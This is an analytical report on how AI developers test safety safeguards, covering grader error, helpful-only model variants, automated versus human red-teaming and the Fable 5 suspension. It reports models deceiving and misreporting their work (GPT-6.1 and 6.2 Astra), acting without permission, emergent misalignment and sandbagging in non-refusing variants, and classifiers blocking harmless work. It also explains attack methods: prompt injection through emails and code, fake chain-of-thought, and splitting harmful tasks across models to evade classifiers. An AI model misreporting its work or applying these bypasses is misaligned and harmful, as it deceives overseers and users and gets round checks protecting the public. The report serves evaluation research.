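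When a model rarely fails, most of the failures a grader records can be false alarms. If the true failure rate is 1%, and the grader catches 90% of failures (*t*) and wrongly flags 2% of safe answers (*f*), the measured rate is 2.9% and about two-thirds of the recorded failures are false alarms. People can check those, but missed failures are more dangerous because usually nobody rereads the answers that passed. If a grader misses some failures but raises no false alarms, a clean result on *n* answers only bounds the true failure rate at 3/(*t* × *n*), so a grader that catches half the failures gives a bound twice as high as a perfect grader would.

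Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, measured how much graders disagree. They applied eight common graders to the same 1,040 answers that two older Llama models gave to harmful requests under attack. The first author also read every answer and judged 48 of them harmful. The reported success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the grader and the model.

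The eight graders agreed with one another on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but they disagreed on 39 of the 48 harmful ones. OpenAI's moderation classifier caught only 13 of the 48, partly because it has no category for misinformation. It also flagged 45 answers that the human reader had judged harmless, including many refusals, apparently because they mentioned bombs or weapons.

These errors changed a conclusion. The human reader found little difference between the two models (4.2% and 5.0%), but the moderation classifier rated Llama 3 as significantly more vulnerable than Llama 2. Another classifier rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though that difference could have been due to chance. The success rate also depended on the cutoff. With a grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, Wan and colleagues got a rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 and above, but 1.3% when they counted only scores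 of 5.

The human labels came from one person, and the models and several of the graders are old, so the exact figures won't apply to a frontier developer's tests. Anthropic's rewind-attacker avoids some of these problems by using a program to check whether a task was completed. But no program can check whether a model handled a conversation about suicide well, so developers still depend on graders that apply a written standard to such conversations.

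### Three graders for fifteen conversations

One way to find out how far to trust a grader is to use several and record where they differ. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) did this on a small scale with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. Each model served as a target, and all three graded every answer. The attacker was a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Owiredu-Ashley had trained on harmful requests, because GPT-4 had refused about 85% of requests to write attacks.

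The attacker pursued five goals against each target, with one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal. It saw the target's answers but not the scores. Each grader received the goal, the scoring guide and the latest answer, and scored the answer from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (complete and usable help). An attack counted as successful if at least two graders gave 4 or more.

The attacker succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times on the first message and once on the second, after it reframed its request. In the other 11, scores settled towards refusal in the later rounds. Treating each new message as an independent attempt would therefore have overstated the danger of a long conversation for these targets and this attacker.

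All three graders agreed on each of the four successes. They differed mostly over whether a refusal was outright or polite, which rarely matters, but Owiredu-Ashley also found several rounds in which one grader's score alone would have led to a different verdict from the other two. Taking the middle of the three scores avoided this. No human labels were available to check the verdicts, and three models with similar training may share blind spots. Each grader also saw only one answer at a time, so the panel could have missed harmful help spread over several answers.

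The attacker's failures may be more instructive. In early trials with up to 30 rounds, it tended to drift from its goal after about 15 rounds and began thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. A test that recorded only the outcome would have counted this as successful resistance by the target. Owiredu-Ashley shortened the conversations and told the attacker to stay on task, but it still refused three times to write an attack, each time when the target was Gemini.

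One conversation per goal and target is too few to rank the three models. Even if the 15 conversations were independent trials of the same kind, four successes would be compatible with a true rate from about 8% to 55%. Owiredu-Ashley, an independent researcher, had planned 6,000 conversations but couldn't afford them.

### No agreed pass mark

Better statistics and graders do not settle what result would be good enough. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that people use the term red-teaming for exercises with no agreed scope and no agreed standard for passing. If a developer sets the scope and standard only after seeing the results, it can describe almost any outcome as a pass. Chouldechova and colleagues note that Feffer and colleagues also identify "dissentive" risks, such as stereotyping and hate speech, where people disagree about what counts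 as harm. No grader can be accurate on these risks until somebody chooses a definition of harm.

Developers have since made some progress on scope by setting capability thresholds, which define particular dangers and how much help with them would be too much. These thresholds are less useful as a pass mark for safeguards, because they define when a model needs safeguards but not how often those safeguards may fail.

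Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the judgement to the grading model. In a preliminary review of nine documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result reported with exact counts of both failures and attempts.

Kaur proposes basing the pass mark on how harmful each wrong decision would be. If a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe, it should approve the release only if the tests cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If an unsafe model fails on 1% of attempts and an acceptable one fails half as often, that takes 915 attempts in a row without a failure. With the acceptable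 model still failing half as often, it takes 9,204 if the unsafe model's failure rate is 0.1% and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. People will disagree about the harms and the starting odds, but if a developer stated its figures before testing, others could dispute those specific figures and the developer couldn't easily change the standard afterwards.

### A release that tests stopped

Developers do sometimes act on bad results. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal why the company was scrapping the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says the model fell short in alignment tests, which assess whether a system does what people intend. It was more deceptive than its predecessor and at times misreported what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking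 the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls this a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests are not a formality. It doesn't rebut the sceptics' main point, since they already accept that a failed test is informative. It also concerned how the model behaves during ordinary work, not whether a criminal could get help from it. When OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, it added safeguards and released the model. Misreporting stopped a release when the cybersecurity finding didn't, perhaps because a developer can use a classifier to keep the public from using a dangerous ability, but it is harder to see what would protect users from a model that misreports its own work.

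OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) says GPT-6.1 had disappointed OpenAI partly in how it reported its work to users. GPT-6.2's system card, as quoted by thezvi, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests, but adds that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. OpenAI's standard evidently allows a new model to be somewhat worse than an older one in this respect. Free Press Journal notes that the Journal's report didn't identify the two safety evaluations on which GPT-6.1 had done worse than its predecessor, so readers of these accounts can't tell how large a decline OpenAI considers unacceptable.

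## Does the non-refusing version show what the released model could do?

A helpful-only variant's failure at a dangerous task limits what anybody could do with the released model only if removing the refusals left its abilities intact, nothing else suppresses them, and no attacker can add to them. In terms of scores on a dangerous task:

best an attacker could reach = variant's score + ability lost in making the variant + ability the variant still withholds + ability the attacker adds

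For example, a variant might score 62% when the threshold is 70%. If making the variant lowered its score by 4 points, withheld answers lowered it by another 3, and an attacker could add 5, the attacker would reach 74%. Testers can't work out these three amounts from the variant's score alone, so they have to estimate them in other ways.

### What it costs to remove refusals

Testers can't measure the lost ability on the dangerous task itself, because the original model refuses to do it. They can compare the two versions on harmless tests that both will take. Zhao and Dong (2025), in *Jinx*, did this with ten models that anyone can download. They trained each one to comply, then gave both versions 100 harmful requests, 448 graduate-level questions from a benchmark called GPQA, and 64 maths problems. These are the results for four models of the Qwen3 family, before and after the training:

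| Size of model (parameters) | Refusals | GPQA score | Maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 235 billion | 96% → 0% | 76.5 → 71.8 | 94.2 → 93.8 |
| 32 billion | 89% → 0% | 66.9 → 62.6 | 87.1 → 80.1 |
| 14 billion | 86% → 0% | 60.3 → 59.1 | 81.6 → 81.3 |
| 8 billion | 84% → 0% | 57.6 → 51.5 | 75.0 → 63.3 |

Zhao and Dong call the loss minor, and it is small for some of the models, but the 8-billion-parameter model lost nearly 12 points in maths. Some of the loss could be chance, since one maths problem is worth about 1.6 points, though all eight scores fell. A loss of four or five points matters much more if the variant is close to a threshold than if it is far below one.

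The loss may be avoidable. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI made a helpful-only version of gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published in August 2025. OpenAI added a stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. After mild tuning of the training settings, refusals fell to nearly zero while scores on benchmarks such as GPQA held steady. Zhao and Dong describe their recipe as relatively simple, so the difference may be due to how carefully each team trained its model. But GPQA consists of exam questions, and a model could keep its score while getting worse at projects that take days.

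A low refusal rate doesn't show that a model has kept its abilities. In *Illusory Safety*, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) produced a model that refused only 1.7% of harmful requests and got an excellent score for harmfulness, but it had stopped reasoning and gave much worse answers.

### Side effects in five non-refusing models

A variant can keep all its knowledge and still perform below its ability in tests. Khursheed, Sosis and Roger, in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* (2026), looked for such problems in five models: Anthropic's helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; the 32-billion-parameter Jinx model; and a version of Qwen3.5 with refusal suppressed inside the network by a method called "abliteration".

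The team gave the models harmful requests from StrongREJECT, then asked the models how they felt about complying. The team also asked open-ended questions that tend to bring out harmful aims, played users with delusions, and tried system prompts that told the models to refuse. These tests measured behaviour, not skill at dangerous tasks, so the last column of this table is an inference from their results.

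| Defect | Where it appeared | Likely effect on a capability test |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5 often, Opus 4.5 sometimes | Too low |
| Regrets having complied | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 | None on single questions, perhaps too low on long projects |
| Shows harmful aims in unrelated conversations | Jinx often, Sonnet 4 rarely, altered Qwen somewhat | Too low or too high, depending on the task |
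| Agrees with users' delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, altered Qwen | Too low where a person relies on its advice |
| Gives slanted answers on subjects that are sensitive in China | Jinx, altered Qwen | Too low on those subjects |
| Complies even when the system prompt tells it to refuse | Most of the five | None |

Leftover refusals are the easiest defect to deal with, because testers can see them, count them and try again. An answer that complies but isn't the model's best is harder to notice. The Qwen results are an example, though they concern politics rather than weapons. With reasoning switched on, the original Qwen3.5 refused about 21% of questions on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and answered another 72.5% from the party's point of view. The altered version refused none, but 96.5% of its answers took the party's point of view. A tester who counted only refusals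 would have concluded that the alteration had worked perfectly. Something similar could happen in biology if the altered model gave vague or incomplete answers where the original refused.

Jinx still refused some of these questions, although it refused none of Zhao and Dong's 100 harmful requests. A variant that complies with every request on one list may therefore refuse questions on subjects the list doesn't cover.

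A model that agrees with delusions may also be a poor adviser on weapons, because a good adviser tells people when their plan won't work. If the training that removes refusals also makes a model less willing to contradict the user, experts working with the variant will get less help than they would from an equally knowledgeable model that pointed out their mistakes. Some of the poor strategic judgment that Anthropic reported in Mythos 5.1 could therefore be specific to the helpful-only snapshot its experts mostly used. This is speculative, since Khursheed and colleagues tested older models. A multiple-choice test would probably miss a model's reluctance to contradict users, and a participant who likes being agreed with might rate the model too highly.

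Regret wouldn't affect a test that ends after one answer, but a model that disavows its earlier answers might become less useful for the rest of a project lasting hours. Khursheed and colleagues take the regret as a sign that these models have learned to comply with requests without learning a consistent character.

The harmful aims are a case of emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way makes it behave badly in others. Jinx's outputs included suggestions that users commit crimes, wishes for world domination and sometimes invented system instructions to ignore human laws. Sonnet 4's version mostly produced wishes for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better. A model with harmful aims might give its tester bad advice, which would lower its score, or take drastic steps without asking, which could raise its score on a test of autonomous hacking.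 It would also poorly represent the released model in any test of how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful.

OpenAI has seen the same problem in its own variants. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a helpful-only version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 7% of the time before any further training. Training it on some harmless human-written data, or on examples of cheating at tasks, raised that rate up to threefold. OpenAI also rewarded its reasoning model o3-mini for giving incorrect information or insecure code, and the resulting misalignment was strongest in a helpful-only version. Training a variant further to bring out more of its ability may therefore make it less like the released model in other respects.

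### Training compliance and training a character

Khursheed and colleagues made their own variants of Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to find out where the defects come from. In their simplest method, which they call anti-refusal training, they first trained the model on examples of compliance with harmful requests, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance, mixing in maths problems to preserve general ability.

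The models trained this way had most of the same defects. They very often expressed regret when asked about a harmful answer, agreed with deluded users, and kept complying when the system prompt told them to refuse. Their misalignment generally grew as training continued. It was subtle in Haiku, which often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer unprompted.

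Any extra training can disturb a model, so the team repeated the first stage but replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data. Those models still rarely complied with harmful requests and showed no egregious misalignment. The harmful examples therefore seem to be responsible, although this control didn't include the reinforcement learning.

The wording of the examples may also matter. When the team trained one Qwen model on three sources' answers to the same requests, the amount of misalignment varied with the source. They describe these experiments as cursory. A reader who had spent a week on similar experiments commented that enthusiastic or openly obedient answers caused far more misalignment than plain instructions.

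Leaving out harmlessness training has problems too. The team taught several base models to follow instructions using only harmless maths, and some still often refused harmful requests. Anti-refusal training also tended to cause more misalignment in base models than in models that already had harmlessness training.

The alternative was to train the model to be a consistent character. Khursheed and colleagues wrote a "constitution" describing an assistant that helps with everything, but also obeys a system prompt that tells it to refuse and answers politically sensitive questions objectively. They tried two ways of teaching it:

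- They added questions and answers about the constitution to both stages of anti-refusal training.
- They did the same, but between the two stages they also trained the model on invented documents based on the constitution.

Both methods reduced misalignment and regret, made the models more likely to refuse when the system prompt told them to, and reduced the slant in the Qwen models' answers. The models still complied with nearly all harmful requests. To check whether the misalignment was only hidden, the team had the models answer harmful requests and then asked them about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below the level of other helpful-only models.

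The character training didn't stop the models from agreeing with delusions, even though some of it was meant to. That is the most worrying result for tests where people rely on the model's advice. The models trained on documents also deliberately underperformed more often on some tasks, and they often described themselves as harmless assistants when asked how they had been trained. Many helpful-only models showed less sympathy for users. When a user described a bereavement or breakup and then asked an unrelated question, these models answered the question without mentioning what had happened. A colder model might be worse at winning people's trust, which is part of what Anthropic's highest tier for political manipulation requires.

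Most of these defects come from making the variant crudely, and a developer can reduce them. Outsiders can't tell how much developers have reduced them, because Anthropic hasn't published how it trained the variants that Khursheed and colleagues tested, and those variants differed a lot from one another. A system card would be more convincing if it reported the variant's leftover refusals and its willingness to correct a user next to its capability scores.

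### Training a model for the dangerous task itself

Even a perfect helpful-only variant doesn't show how much more capable someone with the weights could make the model by training it for a harmful task. Wallace and colleagues tried to measure this before OpenAI released gpt-oss.

They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and millions of dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning system on the larger version of the model, which has about 117 billion parameters. After removing its refusals, they trained one copy for biology, with web browsing and specialist data, and another for cybersecurity, with a terminal and 264 hacking challenges.

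In biology, the training made a large difference. The released model scored zero on a set of long questions about making biological threats because it always refused. The trained version scored above the approximate human expert level of 20%. It was still below expert level at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built extra training data for that skill. On four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well on average as a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

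Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and from web browsing. A helpful-only variant would therefore have shown most of what this attacker could achieve, but only if it had good search tools. That supports Anthropic's choice to give its biology participants search and research tools.

The cybersecurity training achieved very little. The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, but within the margin of error. Neither version could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. Although the model was trained on challenges with a browser available, it didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing found something useful only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, mishandling tools and giving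 up too early, which training on hacking challenges didn't fix.

This last finding may not carry over to newer models. gpt-oss was a weak agent by the standards of late 2026, and a model that manages its time and tools well might gain more from specialist training. It might also gain less if its developer has already trained it heavily on similar work.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its safety advisory group concluded that even the trained versions did not reach High, the level below Critical in OpenAI's policy. The argument rested largely on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High. METR (2025), one of three outside reviewers of the method, objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for High. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them. The comparison is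 fairly good evidence that gpt-oss was no more dangerous than o3, but outsiders have to trust OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below High.

The review had limits. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve what it published. The reviewers first saw results for another model, o4-mini, and could only recommend changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. The reviewers still improved the study. At METR's urging, OpenAI reported results for a version with only its refusals removed, which lets readers tell a refusal from a lack of ability. OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations.

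### When an attacker could go further

Even this study may not have found the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say they could have fallen short because their training sets were small, their software for running the model was simple, and they did no further training on large collections of text.

The last of these matters because OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training text and roughly halved several other biological datasets. Removing refusals can't restore knowledge that the model never acquired, but an attacker could try to add it. The team found some evidence that putting the missing text back might not help much. On biology tests, gpt-oss did about as well as o4-mini, which had similar general ability and was trained on the full amount of biology. But the comparison provides little evidence about the most hazardous documents, and the team still lists restoring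 them as a possible source of further gains.

An attacker can also exceed a variant's reported score by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the trained model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional hacking challenges. That might be practical for a well-funded group looking for flaws in a private copy of software, where failures have few consequences and success is easy to check. It would be much harder on a live network, where each failed attempt could alert the defenders. In biology, an attacker may need weeks in a laboratory to discover that an answer was wrong. The team also had several copies of the model answer each biology question and took the most common answer, but this brought no improvement.

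METR notes that OpenAI's threat model left out better-resourced actors. A biology company might spend heavily on retraining an open model for legitimate research and then publish the result, and a criminal could build on that model without paying for the retraining. Testing gpt-oss before release would not show what the retrained model could do.

The gap is smaller for a model that people can use only through its developer's service. Without the weights, an attacker can't remove its refusals by retraining, and has to find a jailbreak or split a harmful project into innocent-looking requests. Wallace and colleagues used the helpful-only o3 as an approximate upper limit on what such an attacker could get. A good non-refusing version is a reasonable upper limit for this kind of access, and may even overstate what an attacker could get, since jailbreaks often make answers worse. If the developer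 is also worried about theft of the weights, it needs a test closer to the gpt-oss study.

### Testing one snapshot and releasing another

A variant can also differ from the released model because the developer made it from a different snapshot. Wallace and colleagues evaluated a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, which they say had similar abilities to the final one. The model card used the release version, so its numbers are not exactly comparable with those from their evaluations. Anthropic likewise described the earlier snapshot it used in its biology tests as representative.

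Readers could judge such claims better if developers gave the variant and the released model the same harmless tests and published both sets of scores. Most of OpenAI's biology tests would work for this, because they ask about ordinary laboratory problems and the released gpt-oss seldom refused them. The comparison needs enough questions, though. If both versions score around 50% on *n* questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference between them is about

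1.96 × √(0.5/*n*)

OpenAI's protocol test has 108 questions, so the margin of error on the difference between the two versions' scores is about 13 points. With GPQA's 448 questions, the margin is still 6.5 points. Asking both versions the same questions, and repeating each one several times, makes the comparison more precise, but a short test could easily show "no significant difference" despite a five-point loss.

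Tests on harmless subjects also can't detect a difference that appears only on dangerous ones. A variant might match the released model on everyday laboratory work and still give vague answers about pathogens. Testers could look for this by having an expert check whether its answers become less specific as the subject becomes more dangerous, or by comparing variants made in different ways. If a retrained variant and an abliterated one fail at the same steps, the model probably lacks the ability. If one succeeds where the other fails, the better score is closer to what an attacker could reach.

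Differences between the variant and the released model matter more the closer the variant comes to the threshold. If Anthropic was right that the helpful-only Opus 5 was far from being able to run an influence operation by itself, losing a few points when the variant was made would hardly have changed the conclusion. Anthropic has less room for error in biology, where it treats its recent models as past the lower threshold and relies partly on helpful-only results to argue that they fall short of the higher one.

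## Do automated attackers find what skilled people find?

If an automated attacker finds nothing, that is reassuring only if skilled people would have found nothing either.

Dheekonda, a co-author of the paper on Dreadnode's attack agent, told Help Net Security that nobody had formally compared the agent with expert human operators. He thinks skilled people are still better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, new combinations of exploits, and attacks on kinds of system that few people have attacked. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* also treats automation as a complement to people, who can find a diverse range of problems while machines produce examples and attacks on a larger scale.

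### GPT-Red and 464 people

OpenAI reports a much stronger result for automated attacks. Its trained attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 84% of the scenarios in a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, compared with 13% for people, according to the company's announcement.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the original competition, which Gray Swan ran with $40,000 in prizes. In three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded. In each scenario, participants tried to make an AI agent take a specified harmful action by changing one piece of outside material, such as an email or a code file. In 34 of the 41 scenarios, they also had to keep the agent's final reply from revealing the attack.

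OpenAI gave people and GPT-Red the same scenarios, goals and target (GPT-5.1), and the same fixed place to put the attack. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios.

GPT-Red concentrated on GPT-5.1 and could test its drafts on that model. People could also try an attack and read the agent's reply before submitting it, but they spread their effort over 13 models whose names the organisers had hidden. GPT-5.1 was added only for the last part of the competition and drew fewer attempts than any other model. GPT-Red also had an easier task if OpenAI's copy counted any harmful action as a success, without requiring concealment.

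Wallace and colleagues showed how much access to the target, GPT-5.1, matters. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote one attack without that access. It did much better when it could try out its attacks first, and GPT-Red did better still. GPT-Red's lead over the people therefore probably came partly from practising on the target and partly from its training.

The 13% is also hard to interpret. It is higher than the share of attempts that succeeded against any of the 13 models (0.5% to 8.5%), but lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one participant succeeded (35% or more for every model). One possible explanation is that OpenAI replayed human attacks saved from the competition. Dziemian and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 2,679 successful attacks, with at most nine for each model in each scenario, so at most about one in seven were attacks on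 GPT-5.1. If OpenAI used that collection, it compared human attacks aimed mostly at other models with attacks that GPT-Red had refined against GPT-5.1. However, OpenAI's announcement describes the human attacks as attacks on GPT-5.1, so this is only a guess.

The average result in a public competition is also a poor measure of its best participants. Participants' experience varied, and a few skilled ones produced a disproportionate share of the results. Dziemian and colleagues found five attack templates that worked across several models and scenarios with only small changes, and four of these each came from a single person. The most widely useful template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

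People and automated attackers also found some of the same techniques. Participants made nearly 14,000 attempts with fake chain-of-thought attacks, which an early version of GPT-Red had discovered on its own. These attempts succeeded 4.3% of the time, the highest rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

People did far better in an earlier competition, which *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used to test published defences. Between them, more than 500 participants succeeded in every scenario. This combined result is closer to what a public product faces, since one person's discovery can spread to others.

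The GPT-Red comparison is good evidence that a trained attacker can beat typical contestants at writing prompt injections once someone has specified the scenario and goal. Wallace and colleagues don't claim that GPT-Red is better than people in general, and they note that people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it never tries.

### Three outside tests of Fable 5.1

Before releasing Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic had three outside organisations attack the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Two did at least part of the work by hand, and the third used an automated attacker.

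| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, but four with the help of a second model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing an attacker could use as a weapon |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade | 24 scenarios with flawed code and 200 chat queries | No working exploits, and useful information on two queries |

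Trajectory Labs asked the model for exploits, or working attacks, against publicly documented software flaws. Its testers reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic read the transcripts and judged that one of the 11 was permitted work, because the model had found a flaw and repaired it.

In the other ten sessions, the testers divided the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually. Fable 5.1 never saw the target or the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated the aim. Six of these sessions produced no working exploit. In the remaining four, the testers got one by bringing in a less capable model. In three of those, the less capable model assembled the attack from general material that Fable 5.1 had written. In the fourth, which concerned a famous flaw from 2021, Fable 5.1 wrote some of the components and ran the script that combined them,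 while the other model wrote the part that aimed the attack at the target. The testers didn't find a universal jailbreak, and each success took a lot of manual work.

Gray Swan trained Shade on many red-teaming strategies, including techniques people had used on its competition platform. Shade can therefore repeat human discoveries on a large scale, which makes it a good check on whether known techniques still work. Its failure is weaker evidence about techniques nobody has tried yet. In the code scenarios, Shade got Fable 5.1 to identify flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them, both of which Anthropic permits. Of the 200 chat queries, 100 were harmful and 100 had both legitimate and harmful uses. Shade's only two successes were in the second group. By the rule of three, no successes in 100 harmful queries is compatible with a success rate of up to about 3% on similar queries.

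The testers at Trajectory Labs and Shade had different tasks, so these results don't show that the testers beat Shade. The testers probably also used software to send many of their requests, since they made 88 an hour. The more important difference is that they looked for ways to use Fable 5.1 as one tool among several.

### Why dividing the work defeats a simple test

Most tests check whether an attacker can get a complete harmful result from one model, usually within one conversation. But an attacker can also divide a project among several conversations or models. A classifier can assess only the material it receives, and each part may look like ordinary programming. The harmful purpose may appear only when the parts are combined, possibly on the attacker's own computer.

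Suppose an attack has ten steps. A freely available model completes each of the eight easier steps 90% of the time, but each of the two hardest only 10% of the time. If the steps are independent, this model will finish the attack about 0.4% of the time. A stronger, protected model refuses to help with the attack as a whole, so testing it alone gives a success rate of zero. But if it completes each hard step 90% of the time when given that step without context, the two models together will finish the attack 35% of the time.

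Neither model looks dangerous in a separate test, even though the combination is. To measure the protected model's contribution, a tester has to compare two results:

added danger = success with both models − success with the weaker model alone

Without the second figure, nobody can tell how much Fable 5.1 contributed to Trajectory's four exploits. Anthropic expects that less capable models would produce comparable results without help, which is plausible because the flaws were public and one was very well known. But Anthropic gives no results from running those models alone.

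People thought of using a second model to supply the missing parts here, but an automated attacker with no refusals, like the one in Anthropic's rewind-attacker test, could supply them itself. The tester would then also have to run the attacker without access to the target, to see how often it succeeds alone.

Better classifiers can only partly solve this problem, because the harmless-looking parts often are harmless for most users. A developer can also look for suspicious patterns across an account's conversations, but it can't see what the customer does with another company's model.

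### When the target is more capable than its attacker

Developers usually test their newest model, which is often more capable than the model attacking it. In 2025, for example, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.5 attacked the more capable Claude Opus 4. In such a test, a low success rate might mean that the safeguards are strong, or only that the attacker was too weak to test them properly.

For *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from 22 open models and used them to attack 29 targets, making more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used PAIR, TAP, Crescendo and a persuasion-based method on 50 harmful goals, with up to 25 attempts at each. The team measured general capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

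More capable models were better attackers, and their average success rose almost in a straight line with their exam scores. They were also harder to break as targets. Success fell slowly as the target's score approached the strongest attacker's, then quickly once the target was ahead.

The team described the gap with a formula in which *a* is the attacker's score and *t* is the target's, both as fractions:

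gap = ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)) − ln(*t* / (1 − *t*))

This treats a rise from 90% to 95% as a bigger step than one from 50% to 55%, because it halves the remaining errors. The middle curve for their targets then predicts the success rate *s*:

ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Panfilov and colleagues used this curve to forecast how well human red-teamers would do, assuming that a person would score 89.8% on the exam. It gives these predictions:

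| Target's exam score | Gap | Predicted success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.79 | 64% |
| 89.8% | 0 | 31% |
| 95% | −0.77 | 11% |
| 98% | −1.72 | 2% |

If this is right, human testers, like older models, will become less effective as targets improve, and a clean result from them will mean less. It also suggests that a developer should use a helpful-only version of the new model as the attacker, since that would nearly close the capability gap between attacker and target. After release, outsiders will eventually have attackers at least as capable as the target. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing products whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

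But the forecast depends heavily on the exam score as a measure of attacking skill, and on the assumption that a person who scores 89.8% attacks like a model with that score. People also carry what they learn from one goal to the next, which the four automated methods don't do. Panfilov and colleagues found that attackers' success was more closely related to their scores in social sciences than in technical subjects. They suspect that persuasion and psychological insight matter. Someone could be very good at both without doing well on the exam.

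Four early Llama models were also much harder to break than their scores predicted, apparently because of how Meta trained them. A developer can therefore make a model more resistant without making it more capable, and the reverse is presumably possible too.

Later results only partly support the idea. In the prompt-injection competition, where the attackers were people, attacks succeeded slightly less often against more capable models, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and with so few models could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a graduate-level science test, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a model's family and training mattered more than its general capability. But within the Claude family, the more capable models were consistently harder to break.

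Exam scores alone also wouldn't have predicted GPT-Red's advantage over GPT-5.5, which comes from specialised training. Panfilov and colleagues foresaw that such training could make a difference, but noted that trained attackers had often done poorly against new targets. GPT-Red did well on scenarios and targets outside its training, which weakens that objection.

A developer that reports a low success rate should therefore say how capable its attacker was and whether it had specialised training.

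### The suspension of Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 was taken off the market in June 2026 because of a finding from outside Anthropic. Anthropic had released it to the public on 9 June, along with the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before the release. It had also given the cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin, so they blocked many probably harmless requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. Outside testers had attacked Fable 5 too, on the same exploit tasks they later used for Fable 5.1.

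Three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control directive, an order restricting foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

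The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities. Every model, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work, which the classifiers had been blocking as a precaution.

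Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier. It says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless coding work. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government approved access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

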